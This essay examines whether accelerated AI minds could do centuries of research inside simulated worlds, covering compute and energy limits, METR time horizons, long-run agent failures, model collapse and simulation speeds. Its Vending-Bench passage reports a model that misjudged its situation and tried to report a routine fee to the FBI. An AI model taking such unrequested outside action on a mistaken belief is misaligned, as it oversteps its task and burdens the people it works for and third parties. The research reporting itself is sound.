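All of this depends on the figure of 10^16, and nobody knows whether it is right. Hutter reports estimates of 10^15 to 10^16, based on counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. The estimates Spigler cites run from 10^13 to 10^25. Colossus 2 could run the whole institute on half its capacity if the lowest estimate is right, but the institute would need about 500 billion such data centres if the highest is. Spigler thinks the highest figures overstate the need, because they come mostly from proposals to copy a brain in detail, which is probably an inefficient way to build a mind.

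Language models give some reason to think that even Spigler's figure of 10^16 operations a second is too high. Gemma 4 31B does about two operations per weight for each token, so producing text at human reading speed takes around 3 × 10^11 operations a second, some 30,000 times fewer. Gemma can't do a scientist's work, and larger models need more operations, but the comparison suggests that the computing requirements of a human brain are a poor guide to what a program needs.

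### The lower limit on energy

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for ordinary computing, known as the Landauer limit. When a computer erases a bit, it takes a memory cell that could have held 0 or 1 and leaves it in one known state. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let that uncertainty simply vanish, so it has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

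E = k_B · T · ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. Takahashi gives the result at room temperature as 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. He puts the energy a modern computer uses to switch one element at about 10^-17 joules, roughly 3,500 times the limit.

One arithmetic operation erases several bits. For numbers with 10 bits of precision, Takahashi's formulas give a loss of between 10 bits, for an ideal circuit, and about 33 for a more realistic one. The minimum is then between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-19 joules per operation. (He gives 10^-18, which is at least ten times more than his own assumptions imply.)

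At that minimum, the institute of 1,000 accelerated minds would run on 16 to 50 kilowatts, less than many car engines produce. Takahashi takes the brain to do 10^16 calculations a second on about 10 watts. At that efficiency, the institute would need 520 megawatts, a little over half of what Colossus 2 uses. With today's chips, it would need about 520 gigawatts. The laws of thermodynamics therefore allow the proposal by a wide margin, and the obstacle is the efficiency of the hardware people know how to make. Takahashi similarly sees no physical law against a cheap device that matches the brain, but expects conventional computers to need a great deal of energy to go far beyond it.

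The limit applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to undo every step, could in principle use less energy. Takahashi is unsure when such machines will be available or how they would work.

### What extra speed does for a mind

Suppose the hardware exists. Hutter also considers what happens if only the world speeds up, rather than the mind alone or both together. This has the same effect on the mind as slowing it down, which need not be bad for it. In his example, somebody held up by very slow colleagues would get more done if those colleagues worked faster. A chemist whose reactions finished ten times sooner would choose each new experiment with more results in hand. Past some point, though, results would arrive faster than she could make sense of them. The operators of a fast-forward machine therefore have to decide how to divide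 the available computing power between the mind and its world.

Hutter also separates speed from intelligence. He writes that people are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they are faster. If two programs always give the same answers and one takes half as long, the faster one isn't obviously more intelligent. In noughts and crosses, a player who knows the perfect strategy gains nothing from a faster brain. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer could ever work through it all, so extra time keeps leading to better moves.

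Research is presumably more like chess, but extra time helps only a mind that can use it. Hutter notes that some programs keep producing better answers the longer they run, while others, especially ones that have to learn about complicated situations, level off below the best possible result. A mind of the second kind would stop making progress after the first few of its thousand years.

A mind that keeps improving may still improve slowly. Takahashi observes that the computing needed for many problems grows exponentially with their size, so more computing gives only a logarithmic benefit. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs 900 times as much computing to look two moves further ahead. Running it 1,000 times faster would let it look only slightly further than that in the same time.

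### One fast mind or many copies?

Operators could use the same computing power to run more minds instead of faster ones. On Spigler's assumptions, 10^18 operations a second would run 100 minds at normal speed or 10 minds at ten times normal speed.

In theory, one fast mind is more useful than a team of slower ones. It can always do the team's work by taking each member's task in turn, but a team can't always match a fast mind because some work can't be divided. If a chemist has 1,000 candidate membranes to assess and each takes a day, 1,000 copies of her can finish in one day. But if she is working out a theory in which each step depends on the one before, the copies have nothing to do until she finishes the current one. Spigler makes the related point that adding minds may stop helping once progress is limited by how fast each one solves problems.

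On current hardware, running more copies of a model is much cheaper than running one copy faster. Once a chip has read the model's weights from memory, it can use them to produce a token for many conversations at once, so the hundredth copy costs much less than the first. A single fast conversation can't share the cost of reading the weights. Chip makers are trying to reduce that cost by dividing up the work. In an arrangement announced by Cerebras, Nvidia's GPUs process the prompt, which they can do for many tokens in parallel, and Cerebras's chips generate the answer.

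Running many minds at once has problems too. Hutter accepts that a larger society may invent more per year, but finds no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that adding members always makes a group more intelligent. Takahashi adds that copies spread over many machines have to wait for one another whenever they need to agree on something. Identical copies also share blind spots, so a thousand of them may all overlook the same thing. For the desalinator's membrane, a sensible operator would probably start with many copies to try different approaches, then use a few fast minds to follow up the promising ones.

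### How long can current systems keep going?

A thousand years of thinking is useful only if later centuries build on sound work from earlier ones. No one has tested an artificial mind for anywhere near that long, but there is evidence about shorter periods.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In March, METR corrected its method,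 which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so once a model can do nearly all of them, estimates beyond that length are guesswork. A reported time horizon of "at least 16 hours" could mean 20 hours or 100.

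The horizon also describes the difficulty of the work, and says little about how long a program can keep running. A model may finish a 12-hour task in one hour, or fail at it after three. And completing half of the tasks is a low standard for work that later work will depend on. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. With a horizon of h hours, its chance of completing t hours' worth without one is

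p = 2^(−t/h)

For h = 16, the chance of success is 18% for a task that takes a 40-hour week and less than one in 10^37 for a task that takes a 2,000-hour working year. The operators would have to keep each task under 14 minutes to be 99% sure of success.

An artificial mind that makes mistakes could still do research for a long time, provided it can find its own errors. People make mistakes all the time too, and science survives because they find and correct many of them. A research programme consists of many tasks, and if something checks each result before the next task begins, a failure wastes only the time spent on that task.

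Horizons have also been growing fast. A thousand working years, at 2,000 hours each, is two million hours, or about 17 doublings beyond 16 hours. Recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months. At that rate, 17 doublings would take less than six years. But the trend would have to hold for tasks 125,000 times as long as any the tests can now measure, and no one has a good argument that it will.

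Research is harder to judge than software, because often nobody knows the right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write.) The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results fit the idea that checking automatically whether code runs is much easier than checking whether a finding is valuable. If that is right, running this kind of agent faster would mostly produce rejected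 papers sooner.

### What goes wrong in long runs

Experiments that leave agents running for a long time have found odder failures. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had language models manage a simulated vending machine. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of two dollars. These tasks are simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the person who tried the same job, but every model had runs that failed. Some models assumed that deliveries had arrived early, or forgot what they had ordered, and never recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had closed, then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

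Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. These models are old now, and newer ones would probably last longer, judging by METR's figures. But the experiment still shows that average performance can hide an occasional collapse, and a rare failure would have many chances to happen in a run of a thousand years.

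Companions could catch such mistakes, or make things worse by repeating them. The company Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) put groups of up to about a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different occupations, voted on changes to a tax and spread a religion from town to town. *Project Sid* also warned that one agent's false statement can mislead others, which then pass it on. The agents formed something like a society, but the experiment didn't show that such a society would make discoveries.

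A mind that learns during a long closed run has a further problem, because it will learn increasingly from its own work. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text written by an earlier version of itself, then repeated the process. Unusual material disappeared from the output first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

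This was a severe test, since each generation's text mostly replaced the original data. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that models did not collapse if each generation's text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. A fast-forward machine could do the same, because it would still have its library of human knowledge after a thousand years.

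Keeping the library prevents the mind from forgetting what people knew in 2026, but doesn't show which of its later ideas are true. In mathematics and programming, the mind can throw out proofs that fail a check and programs that fail a test, and learn from the rest. In a closed run, it can check an idea for a new alloy or drug only against the simulation, so an error in the simulation could go uncorrected for centuries.

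### If the minds have experiences

Long runs also raise the moral question of how to treat the minds inside. Hutter believes that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious, including software. He nevertheless expects virtual lives to be valued less once they are easy to copy, much as cheap machines lowered the value of physical labour. If minds are abundant or have backups, he suggests, it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or even kill them, and laws against experimenting on them may never appear. This is a plausible prediction of how people will behave, but a weak ethical argument, because restoring a mind from a backup doesn't undo what the lost mind went through. Nobody knows whether such a program would have experiences at all. If it did, the institute's 1,000 minds would together live through a million years of them in a week, and if something caused them pain, they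 would endure 36 days of it for each minute the operators took to notice.

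## Can a simulated world run faster than the real one?

Some simulated worlds run trillions of times faster than the real one, and others run hundreds of millions of times slower. Most of the difference comes from the level of detail. A program that treats each planet as a point needs six numbers to describe the planet's position and motion, and can move it forward by days at a time. A program that follows the atoms in a speck of that planet too small to see updates millions of numbers, and each update covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second.

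### From planets to robots

Planetary orbits are among the fastest simulations. In *Mean-element Parareal*, Hippke (2026) simulated the Sun and its eight planets for five billion years in 52 minutes on 64 processor cores, a real-time ratio of about 5 × 10^13. The program moves the planets six days at a time, and a single core needs 69 nanoseconds per step. Astronomers can use such long steps because even Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun. *A new paradigm for reproducing and analyzing N-body simulations of planetary systems* (2017) reports that 2,500 runs of the same length in 2009 took more than six million hours, or about 100 days each.

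The Solar System is chaotic, so these runs don't show where the planets will actually be. Two runs that differ only in how the computer rounds its numbers stop resembling each other within about 100 million years. Each run gives one possible future, and astronomers need many runs to estimate, for example, how often Mercury's orbit becomes dangerously elongated.

A climate model has to cover the air and water over the whole globe. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, divided the Earth into cells 1.25 km across and included the atmosphere, the oceans, the land and the carbon moving between them. On 20,480 chips, they simulated 145.7 days per day. If the cells are half as wide, there are four times as many of them on the map, and the time steps have to be half as long, so the work increases eightfold. For cells of width w on the same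 machine, the ratio is roughly

r = 145.7 × (w / 1.25 km)³

By this rule, the machine would run at the speed of real weather with cells about 240 metres wide. With one-metre cells, it would need five months to simulate one second, and those cells would still be far too coarse to show what happens in a flask.

Widening the cells speeds up the simulation less than the formula suggests, because each chip soon has too little work to do. Klocke and colleagues measured a ratio of about 800 with 10 km cells, and estimated that the practical limit on such chips is about 3,200, with 40 km cells. A model that coarse can't represent individual storm clouds, so climate scientists replace them with statistical formulas.

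In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand called Dactyl on about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, about 17,500 times faster than real time. OpenAI spread the simulation over 6,144 processor cores, so each core ran only about three times faster than reality. The 100 years consisted of many short attempts run in parallel. A training program can learn from all of them, but an engineer who needs the result of one attempt before planning the next gets only the threefold speedup.

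Processor design is especially important to Spigler's argument because his simulated society is supposed to speed itself up by designing better computers. Software that simulates a large chip gate by gate gets through very roughly 1,000 of the chip's clock cycles per second, while the finished chip would run three billion, so simulating one second of the chip's operation takes about five weeks. Engineers can also load the design onto reconfigurable hardware, which may reach a million cycles per second, but that is still 3,000 times slower than the finished chip.

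### A day for 100 microseconds

Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate matter atom by atom. The program gives every atom a position and a velocity, calculates the forces between the atoms, moves them a tiny distance and repeats. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) because atoms in a molecule vibrate so quickly. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) explains that many biological processes take milliseconds, so simulating one may take a trillion steps.

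The first simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023). A picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds. Since then, the company D. E. Shaw Research has built a series of supercomputers, named Anton, that do nothing but molecular dynamics. Shaw and Moraes (2021), in *Anton 3*, reported that a machine with 512 nodes can simulate a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the simulation is slower than nature by a factor of

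86,400 ÷ 0.0001 = 8.64 × 10^8

At that rate, simulating one second would take 27 years. A million atoms of water would fill a cube about 20 nanometres across, thousands of times narrower than a hair.

Smaller systems run a little faster. Anton 3 can simulate 250 microseconds a day with about 100,000 atoms, according to *Latent Representation and Simulation of Markov Processes via Time-Lagged Information Bottleneck* (2023). In *Breaking the mold*, Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) claimed the record for simulation speed in steps, running 1.144 million per second for 200,000 atoms of the metal tantalum on a Cerebras processor the size of a dinner plate. Their steps were shorter than Anton's, so they covered only about 100 microseconds a day. Anton 3 is still in demand. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center announced in its *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* that a 64-node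 machine would start running there in April 2025. A National Academies committee has since allocated research time on it, according to *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026).

Adding chips mostly allows larger simulations, not faster ones. Programmers usually give each chip its own region of space, so twice as many chips can handle twice as many atoms. But atoms near a boundary also interact with atoms on the other side, so the chips have to exchange atom positions at every step, and the time this takes limits the number of steps per second. Perez and colleagues estimate that Frontier, one of the world's largest supercomputers, could simulate trillions of atoms but would cover less than 0.3 microseconds of simulated time a day. They found that, apart from special-purpose machines like Anton, the fastest simulations had stayed at 10,000 to 100,000 steps a second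 since about 2010.

Hippke divided up time instead of space to get around a similar problem. A quick, approximate program estimates where the planets will be at the start of each of 16 stretches of about 1,000 years. The cores then simulate all the stretches at once, and the program uses their results to correct its estimates. After three or four rounds, the estimates are as accurate as an ordinary step-by-step run. With N stretches and K rounds, the speedup can't exceed N/K, and 64 cores made the simulation only 6.7 times as fast. The method also depends on a theory of planetary motion that gives excellent estimates with little computation. It would be much harder to estimate where a million jostling atoms will be.

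Recent work has focused on making atomic simulations larger and more accurate. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports a simulation of 15.1 million silicon atoms on one graphics card, in which a machine-learning model predicts the forces. The simulation processes 142 million atom-steps a second, which is only about nine steps a second for the whole system. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) describes runs with two billion atoms on 1,024 chips.

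| Simulated world | Real-time ratio | Clock time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planets | 5 × 10^13 | 20 femtoseconds |
| Earth, 40 km cells | 3,200 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Earth, 1.25 km cells | 146 | 7 milliseconds |
| Robot hand, one core | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| Processor design, in software | 3 × 10^-7 | 5 weeks |
| A million atoms, Anton 3 | 1.2 × 10^-9 | 27 years |
| 15 million atoms, one graphics card | 9 × 10^-15 | 3.4 million years |

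The last row assumes steps of one femtosecond.

### Exact quantum simulation

Even Anton uses formulas for the forces between atoms instead of simulating electrons. Chemists have fitted these formulas to measurements and quantum calculations. The formulas can fail where an inventor most needs them, such as in a reaction that breaks bonds or a material unlike any used for the fitting.

An exact simulation has to follow the rules of quantum mechanics, and on an ordinary computer its cost grows exponentially. An electron's spin can be up or down, and a quantum description needs one number for each possibility. Two spins have four combinations, three have eight, and n have

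2^n

Storing the exact quantum state of 50 spins takes about 18 petabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per number. Each additional spin doubles that, and 300 spins would require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, each of which has a position as well as a spin.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The computation needed for the most popular one, density functional theory, grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as much. The method works well for many materials but is unreliable for others, including some catalysts and superconductors.

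A quantum computer would remove the memory problem, because 300 of its quantum bits can hold the state of 300 spins. It still couldn't skip ahead in general. Berry, Ahokas and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians*, proved what physicists now call the no-fast-forwarding theorem: no general method can simulate every quantum system for a time t in a number of steps that grows more slowly than t. (A Hamiltonian is the mathematical description of a system's energy, which determines how it changes.)

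Their proof encodes a long list of zeros and ones in the forces of an imaginary system, so that after a time proportional to the length of the list, the system's state reveals whether the number of ones is odd or even. Other researchers had already shown that a quantum computer has to look up at least half the list to get this answer. A simulator that could skip ahead would need fewer lookups, which is impossible.

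The theorem limits how the number of steps grows with the length of time simulated, but not how fast each step runs. Simulating ten times as much time would take ten times as many steps, but a computer with quick enough steps could still run any such system at ten times real time. In practice, the steps are unlikely to be quick enough for chemistry. An operation on an error-corrected quantum computer may take about a microsecond, while electrons can rearrange themselves within a femtosecond. Even if simulating each femtosecond took only one operation, the simulation would run a billion times slower than the real molecule.

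Some systems with a special structure are exceptions. Suppose a system multiplies a number by 7 at every tick and keeps only the remainder after division by some fixed number. Squaring 7 gives the multiplier for two ticks, squaring the result gives the multiplier for four, and so 30 squarings can replace about a billion multiplications. Atia and Aharonov (2017), in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and exponentially precise measurements*, noted that Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, uses this kind of shortcut. They proved that other systems allow one too, including certain particles that don't interact with one another. But most interesting chemistry depends on interactions between particles, which limits how much that result would help an inventor.

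### Skipping the steps

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks that many ordinary processes have no shortcut either, and calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that change colour together according to a fixed rule. Under the one he numbered Rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of these two statements is true, and white otherwise:

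- its left-hand neighbour is black;
- the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour, or both, are black.

Under Rule 30, if the row starts with a single black cell, that cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no pattern that anyone has found. To learn its colour after a million steps, people have to compute the steps. Rule 90, which turns a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, produces a nested pattern, and a formula gives the colour of any cell directly.

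Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the effort needed to find the colour after n steps must grow at least in proportion to n. Irreducibility, like the no-fast-forwarding theorem, rules out only shortcuts, so a laptop can still run Rule 30 far faster than a person with pencil and paper.

A process may also be predictable in outline even if it isn't in detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of such automata into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks obey exactly. Rule 146 is an example. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start, the pattern looks chaotic. But suppose the row is divided into blocks of three,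 and a block counts as black only if all its cells are black. After three steps of the original rule, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. So after 3n steps, a block is black exactly when all 2n + 1 blocks centred on it were black at the start, which can be checked without computing the steps in between.

The shortcut predicts only how long solid black patches last, and in a random row such patches soon disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld found block rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including one that is irreducible in the strong sense that it can run any computer program. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30. For an inventor, the reply to Wolfram is encouraging only when the feature in question survives the simplification. Tyre pressure does, since engineers can calculate it without tracking individual air molecules.

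Takahashi makes a similar distinction for research. He argues that a simulation can run faster than the physical process it models when the goal is to understand large-scale behaviour that follows from known physics. When researchers want new knowledge about the properties of matter itself, the simulation usually takes longer than the real process, because it has to compute a finer level than the one they are asking about. If they don't know what process is at work, they also have to test many hypotheses, which adds more time.

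The ratios in the table fit this well, but the obstacle is less serious than it sounds. Researchers can simulate a small sample of an alloy once, work out its stiffness, and then use that value in any number of fast simulations of bridges. The process being studied also takes up only part of the time a real experiment needs. A chemist may spend a week making a molecule and preparing a measurement that lasts 100 microseconds, and Anton could simulate those 100 microseconds in a day.

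### When the mind outruns its world

These ratios limit how much use an accelerated mind could make of a simulated laboratory. Call its speedup factor s and the world's real-time ratio r. A process that lasts d seconds in the simulated world takes d/r seconds of clock time, and the mind experiences a wait of

s · d / r

A person watching the same process in reality waits d seconds. The mind's wait is no longer than that only if

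r ≥ s

A simulated world has to run at least as fast as the mind studying it, or the mind will have to wait for results. A mind sped up 1,000 times could study planetary orbits or a coarse climate model without delay. But it would wait nearly three years of its own time for the Anton supercomputer to simulate 100 microseconds of molecular motion.

A slow simulation limits how much a faster mind can speed up invention. Suppose an engineer thinks for 100 hours before each test, and the test lasts one hour. A mind running 1,000 times faster does the same thinking in six minutes. If the simulation runs at a tenth of real speed, the test takes ten hours, so the whole round is only ten times as fast as the engineer's. Making the mind another ten times faster would save less than six minutes per round, so the operators would gain more by spending their money on a faster simulation.

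A familiar thought experiment applies the same reasoning to computers. To a mind sped up a million times, a one-gigahertz processor seems to run at one kilohertz. At one addition per tick, it would do 1,000 additions per second of the mind's time, fewer than the 5,000 that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could do in 1946. If a program takes 32 seconds to compile, the mind waits about a year for the result. A simulated room running at 60 frames per second of the mind's time would need 60 million frames per second of ours.

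The mind could start a hundred programs and work on each in turn while the others run. That would keep it busy, but it would still wait a long time to find out about each mistake. It might prefer mathematics, theory or writing, which need less help from a computer. It could still do some useful programming, as people did in the past on very slow machines, and it would have vastly more processors than they did.

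Whether the simulations also speed up depends on why the mind is faster. If all chips have improved, its simulations will run faster too, and the ratio of s to r may hardly change. If the speed comes from hardware built for one particular mind, like the Taalas chips with a language model built into them, the simulations will run no faster.

### Learned shortcuts

A surrogate model can reduce the computation by learning from examples of a slow simulation and then imitating it. *Latent Representation and Simulation of Markov Processes via Time-Lagged Information Bottleneck* applies this idea to two small proteins. The model learns a compressed description of the protein and predicts how it will change over 3.2 nanoseconds. Each prediction replaces more than a million ordinary simulation steps. An ordinary simulation of 100 microseconds would take about three months on one graphics chip and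 ten hours on the Anton 3 supercomputer. The surrogate takes about an hour on the same graphics chip.

Even with that improvement, the simulated protein runs 36 million times slower than a real one. The model also needs ordinary simulations of the protein to learn from, and its results are approximate. It would help operators most when they want many more simulations of a molecule they have already studied, and least when the molecule is new.

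Other surrogates replace only the quantum calculation of the forces and keep the femtosecond steps. Researchers can speed these up by training a small model to imitate a large one. *Foundation-Model Supervision of Distilled Potentials for Million-Atom Molecular Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in tests on silica and a copper–nickel alloy, the small models' densities differed from the large model's by no more than 0.04%. The small models will probably copy the large model's errors just as closely.

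Weather forecasters have had more success. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), which learned from decades of weather records, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute, more than 14,000 times faster than real time. But such models can fail in conditions outside their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FourCastNet on data with all the strongest cyclones removed. It failed to predict the most extreme storms and forecast weaker ones instead. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model was better at predicting them there, apparently because it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere.

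A surrogate may be able to apply what it learned in one place to another, but it can't be trusted to predict an event stronger than any it has learned from. New inventions often fall outside what a surrogate has learned in the same way, since people usually want them to be stronger, lighter or more efficient than anything before them.

Learned world models generate a whole scene without an underlying simulation. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates a world from a written description and lets a user walk around in it. It generates each frame of video from the earlier frames and the user's actions. It runs at 24 frames per second, which is normal speed for video, so its real-time ratio is 1. Google DeepMind said that the worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, but that the range of possible actions is limited and the model doesn't reproduce real places accurately.

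More computing power would probably make such worlds run faster and last longer. They could be useful for teaching a robot to find its way through a warehouse, where most of what matters is visible. They would be less useful for chemistry. If someone in such a world mixed two chemicals for the first time, the model would show a plausible-looking reaction, but it couldn't predict the correct one unless it had learned a good deal of chemistry from its training videos.

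### A copy of the whole Earth

A replica world would need some of this detail everywhere. The highest estimate of the energy required comes from the astrophysicist Vazza (2025), who asked in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* whether we might live in a simulation. He used a limit from physics on how much information an object of a given size and mass can contain, which is about 10^75 bits for the Earth. Writing that many bits once, at the Landauer limit and the temperature of deep space, would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of about 140,000 Suns into energy would release. Vazza also considered a much coarser Earth, with only enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, and found that the power needed was still astronomically large.

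A replica needs far less detail than that, because engineers inside it would never notice most of the information. But simulating atoms is also hopeless on this scale. A human body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms. At the speed of the silicon simulation above, simulating one person in real time would take about 5 × 10^34 graphics cards.

The cheapest plausible replica would simulate people only as minds. With Spigler's figure of 10^16 operations per second for each, eight billion people would need

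8 × 10^9 × 10^16 = 8 × 10^25 operations per second

just to keep pace with reality. That is about 80,000 data centres the size of Colossus 2, which would use several times as much power as the whole world does now. To get from 2026 to 2060 in one year, the operators would need 34 times as many. Spigler's lowest figure of 10^13 would reduce this to about 2,700 data centres, which is enormous but not absurd.

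Even then, the copied engineers would have only a rough imitation of matter to work with. When one of them tested a new battery, the operators would have to simulate its chemistry in detail, far slower than real time, or use an approximation to predict whether it worked. Simulating the chemistry in detail would delay the whole copy, at least if its history depended on the result. An approximation would give the engineers a result in time, but a real battery might behave differently.

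## Can a simulation reveal anything its makers did not put in?

A simulation can show its makers consequences of their rules that they never worked out, but not a rule of nature that they left out because they didn't know it.

People can know all the rules of chess and still miss much of what follows from them. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could often avoid losing to a king and two bishops. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a computer work backwards from every won position with those pieces. It found that the bishops nearly always win, although it can take them 66 moves. Nobody had put that fact into the program, but it followed from rules that fit on a page or two.

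A simulation would not, however, reveal a force its makers had not discovered. In 1896, Henri Becquerel left a uranium salt on a wrapped photographic plate in a dark drawer and later found the plate fogged. The rays that fogged it came mostly from decays caused by the weak nuclear force, which physicists began to describe only in the 1930s. If programmers in 1895 had written a flawless simulation of all the physics they knew, the simulated plate would have stayed blank no matter how often or how fast they ran the program.

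A closed run might still reveal that some rule is missing. Under the physics of 1911, an electron circling a nucleus should give off energy and fall in within about a hundredth of a billionth of a second, so every atom in a simulation based on that physics would have collapsed. Any mind with a library would have noticed the conflict, because the library describes solid objects. But it could not have worked out the missing rule from the conflict alone, and it would have noticed no conflict if the library contained no observations affected by that rule.

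### Laws that a designer wrote

Hutter writes that inhabitants of a virtual world who are cut off from outside and know the program they run on would not look for a theory of everything, because they would already have one. He also lists new physics among the things that would be hard or impossible to discover in a virtual world. The inhabitants would still have plenty to find out, just as chess players do even though they know the rules. If they didn't know their program, they might work it out by experiment, but the people outside would learn nothing from that, because they already have the source code.

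Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DISCOVERYWORLD*, built a small world of this kind to test whether AI agents can do science. It consists of about 20,000 lines of code and a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where an agent can pick things up, use instruments and talk to other characters. The 120 tasks cover eight subjects, including chemistry, archaeology and rocket science. In one, the agent has to start a reactor by tuning its crystals. It measures them with several instruments and should discover that only one reading matters, and that

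crystal frequency = 96 × densitometer reading + 102

The program scores the agent on whether it takes the right steps and completes the task. A person or a language model also compares the agent's explanation with the correct one, which is known because the designers wrote the law.

The best agents of 2024 struggled with most of the tasks. To succeed, an agent has to form a hypothesis, test it and discard irrelevant measurements, which is much like doing research. Such worlds could therefore train an AI mind to be a better scientist, and that skill might carry over to real data. But the formula contains no information about real crystals, so nobody could use it to build a better reactor.

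Most engineering can be done with the known laws of physics. Spigler points out that engineers already do part of their development work in simulation software. An aircraft wing obeys laws that physicists wrote down in the nineteenth century, and designers still find better wings by computing what those laws imply.

### Is running a simulation a kind of experiment?

Philosophers of science disagree about what kind of evidence a simulation provides. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish discovery, in which somebody observes part of the world, often after interfering with it, from inference, in which somebody works out what follows from things they already know. They hold that computer simulations are always inferences, even when they use random numbers and seem to turn up something new at every step.

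One of their examples takes random numbers x between 0 and 1, computes √(1 − x²) for each, and averages the results. In one series, the average was 0.8163 with 100 numbers, 0.7959 with 1,000 and 0.7851 with 10,000. Nobody knew the individual numbers beforehand, but the average approaches π/4, or about 0.7854, because the formula describes a quarter of a circle. A patient enough person could check every step, as in any other calculation.

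On this view, an AI in a closed fast-forward run can only reason, at great length, from what people knew when the run began. Its conclusions may be new and valuable. But if a premise is wrong, such as the formula for how water passes through a membrane, nobody has good reason to trust the designs that depend on it.

*Why computer simulations are not inferences* replies that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but that scientists don't use them or learn from them the way they do with arguments. It calls them surrogate experiments, in which scientists knowingly work on the wrong kind of thing. Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a simulation study is a material experiment in a straightforward sense, because a computer is a physical object that the researcher sets up, starts and observes. She also questions how much it matters whether the object studied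 is made of the same material as the one researchers want to learn about.

If Parker is right, nobody should dismiss a simulated battery just because it consists of electrical signals in a chip instead of lithium. The operators would have to show that it resembles a real battery in the respects that determine whether the battery works. They might be able to show this for its weight but not for its lifetime. Emily Parke similarly argues that whether an experiment supports stronger conclusions than a simulation, or is more surprising, depends on the case.

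Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, accepts that a simulation can be better than any experiment researchers are able to do. For example, nobody can experiment on next week's weather, but forecasters simulate it quite well. She compares two equally skilled researchers, one who experiments and one who simulates, who start with the same knowledge and ask the same question about the actual world. She argues that the one who experiments is better off if something neither of them knows helps to determine the answer.

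Her main example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at gold foil a few atoms thick and found that some bounced almost straight back. At the time, physicists knew that atoms contain positive charge but not how it is distributed. Geiger and Marsden didn't need to know, because the gold itself had the right distribution. A programmer simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to choose a distribution, and the result would have depended on that choice. Ernest Rutherford later explained the scattering by proposing that the atom has a nucleus. A programmer could then have included a nucleus in the simulation, but only by using knowledge that Geiger and Marsden didn't have when they got their result.

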